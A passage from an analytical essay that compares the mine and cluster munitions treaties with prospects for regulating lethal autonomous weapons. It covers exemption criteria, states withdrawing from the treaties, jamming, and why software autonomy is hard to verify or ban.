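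The negotiators finally filled the space with criteria that a weapon must meet together. Under Article 2(2)(c) of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a munition is exempt if:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
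- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The article requires these features to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. The limit on numbers and the requirement to detect a target serve the first aim, and the electronic mechanisms serve the second. The minimum weight excludes the small bomblets that armies used to scatter by the hundred. Unlike Amended Protocol II, the article sets no permitted failure rate. After the dispute over the M85, it made sense to rely on features that an inspector can count, weigh or find by taking the weapon apart.

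The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets the criteria for the exemption. It releases two submunitions, which spin as they descend on parachutes and scan a few hectares of ground with heat and radar sensors. If the readings match an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a slug of metal through the vehicle's roof. Otherwise it destroys itself. *Convention on cluster munitions*, published by Rheinmetall, one of the companies behind the shell, reproduces the exemption. The American CBU-105 bomb also detects vehicles by itself, but the treaty bans it because it releases 40 submunitions of about 3.4 kilograms each.

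If a gun crew fires a SMArt 155 shell into a wood where it expects tanks, the submunitions choose which vehicles to hit. The shell would therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. In 2008, negotiators treated the ability to select a target as a safeguard, which was reasonable when the alternative was to scatter bomblets across the wood. The shell is also limited in scope, because its search lasts seconds and each submunition can strike only once.

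But the exemption sets no standard for how well the sensor must distinguish a tank from a bus. A submunition designed to detect and hit a single bus would satisfy the third criterion. The negotiators wrote a good rule against scattered explosives, but it leaves the main problem with autonomous weapons to the general law.

Some governments outside the 2008 treaty wanted a weaker CCW protocol, with exemptions in a technical annex like the one in a draft submitted to the United Nations (2010). In 2011 about 50 governments rejected the resulting text because it would have permitted weapons that the 2008 treaty banned. Rejecting it still left them with a treaty of their own. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty in November 2026 and accepted a mandate that promised much less than they wanted.

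### Exact limits and public support

The history of mines suggests that a technical limit, such as requiring mines to be at least as detectable as eight grams of iron, can be exact but hard to rally people behind. Photographs of amputees moved people to demand an end to mines, and improving the mines did little to meet that demand.

The limits discussed for autonomous weapons are just as hard to turn into a campaign slogan, and they are also inexact. A manufacturer can design a mine to stop working within 120 days, but it can do much less with the December draft's instruction to limit how long an operation lasts, because the draft gave no figure. Diplomats could set separate limits for different types of weapon, as Amended Protocol II does for mines scattered from the air and mines laid by hand, but governments would then have to negotiate many more numbers.

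The cluster munitions treaty is a partial exception to this pattern. Campaigners asked for a ban and never had to build a movement around technical criteria such as the four-kilogram threshold, which diplomats put into an exemption. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same by banning the whole category and exempting, for instance, guns that fire only at incoming missiles. Any government that wanted another exemption would have to justify it with evidence. Under the two-tier approach, by contrast, a weapon that follows the rules remains lawful unless someone shows that it belongs in the prohibited group.

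If the method were applied to everything in paragraph 25, the list of exemptions would probably become very long. It would have to deal with Phalanx, radar-seeking munitions, SMArt 155 and many kinds of anti-vehicle mine, and each concession would encourage somebody to ask for another. The method looks more promising for anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Apart from mines, armies have fewer of them to exempt, and campaigners can easily explain the demand that "machines must not hunt people".

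### Which states a simple ban loses

The Ottawa and cluster munitions treaties also suggest that a simple ban attracts public support but fails to bring in the states that hold the weapon. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are outside the mine ban, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Russia has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, so the ban has not restrained one of the most important armies.

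But many countries with large stocks did join the mine ban, and its members have destroyed 55 million mines. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions when it withdrew from the treaty banning them in March 2025. It had hoped other countries in the region would join too, but they had not. So a ban mainly loses states that expect to need the weapon, whether or not they already have it.

Lithuania also argued, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), that greater precision and self-destruct features had made cluster munitions safer. It could have bought exempt weapons like SMArt 155 without leaving the treaty, so it evidently wanted others too. Even a carefully drawn technical exemption did not keep Lithuania in the treaty once it feared an attack.

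Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW. Whether states expect to need the weapons is a better guide to what would happen later than whether they have them now. France, Germany, Italy and Sweden have substantial arms industries and were ready to negotiate in 2025, but a direct threat could change their minds, as it changed Finland's about the mine ban. Poland, which gave notice that year that it would leave the mine ban, also abstained in the General Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons.

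Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, shows that a ban can keep the major powers' support if they have little use for what it forbids. Negotiators on autonomous weapons would need to find a type that alarms the public and that armies can do without. Very small weapons that hunt people in cities may be the best candidate. Protocol IV is also a reason to act early, before any army depends on such weapons.

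Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions moved to a new forum after one failed attempt each in the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared* points out that by 2021, campaigners against autonomous weapons had stayed in the CCW for two conference cycles, partly because of the pandemic. They have since stayed for a third. This kept the major powers in the talks, but during those years armies learned how autonomy could be useful to them.

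### When war changes what states will accept

War has moved governments both toward weapon bans and away from them. The harm from mines and cluster munitions helped bring about the bans on both. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then persuaded five countries that they needed mines again, even though mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84% of them civilians.

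Timing helps to explain this. Mines are most useful to an army during a war, but they keep injuring civilians for decades afterwards. In the 1990s many governments felt safe, while hospitals in former war zones were still treating mine victims every week. Governments near Russia now see invasion as a closer danger than their own future minefields.

Jamming has made autonomy attractive in a similar way. Commanders immediately see the benefit of a drone that can finish a strike without its radio link. Harm caused by autonomy is much harder to identify, because wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot or a machine chose the wrong vehicle. A drone that explodes also doesn't remain in a field where it could injure somebody twenty years later. Fighting is therefore likely to produce stronger evidence for autonomous weapons than against them, even if they kill many civilians.

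A bargain is still possible. Jamming most directly gives armies a reason to use drones that continue towards a vehicle the pilot has already marked, and paragraph 25 does not cover those drones. Negotiators could point to this, as their predecessors pointed to rangefinders in 1995, and tell armies that they may keep the function they use most while accepting limits on drones that find targets by themselves. The offer will become less attractive as software improves and drones of the latter kind prove useful in battle. Jamming could also become less important if armies connect more of their drones by cable.

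### Why autonomy is harder to ban than a mine

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the earlier treaties dealt with objects, while autonomy is a function of software. A deminer can find eight grams of iron in the ground. Inspectors can watch a government destroy its last mines, and anyone who later sees new ones knows that something has changed. If a drone has both supervised and autonomous modes, the only thing to destroy may be a file, and its owner can keep a copy.

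This also makes a treaty easier to abandon. Finland left the Ottawa mine ban treaty in January 2026 but does not plan to start producing mines until 2028, because it first has to organise production. A country that gave up autonomous targeting could restore it in a day if it still had the drones. Its neighbours would get almost no warning, so a long notice period would protect them less than it does under the Ottawa treaty.

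Campaigners against autonomous weapons also lack a characteristic injury to show people. Blinding lasers threatened sight, and mines tore off feet and legs, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. Without records from inside the weapon, doctors in a field hospital could not count the victims of autonomous weapons as earlier doctors counted mine victims.

Finally, the software in autonomous weapons may get better at recognising soldiers, which a mine never does. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if campaigners condemn these weapons for being unable to tell civilians from combatants, the weapons will become acceptable once people believe the software can do so. The two prefer to put human dignity first. That argument would still apply if the software improved, although the polls suggest it currently persuades fewer people than warnings about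 mistakes.

Technical limits have the opposite problem, because they need revision whenever the software changes significantly. The CCW's parties took 16 years to replace their first protocol on mines, even though mines had hardly changed in that time. A numerical standard for target recognition could be out of date in two or three years, and any party could block a new one under the consensus rule.
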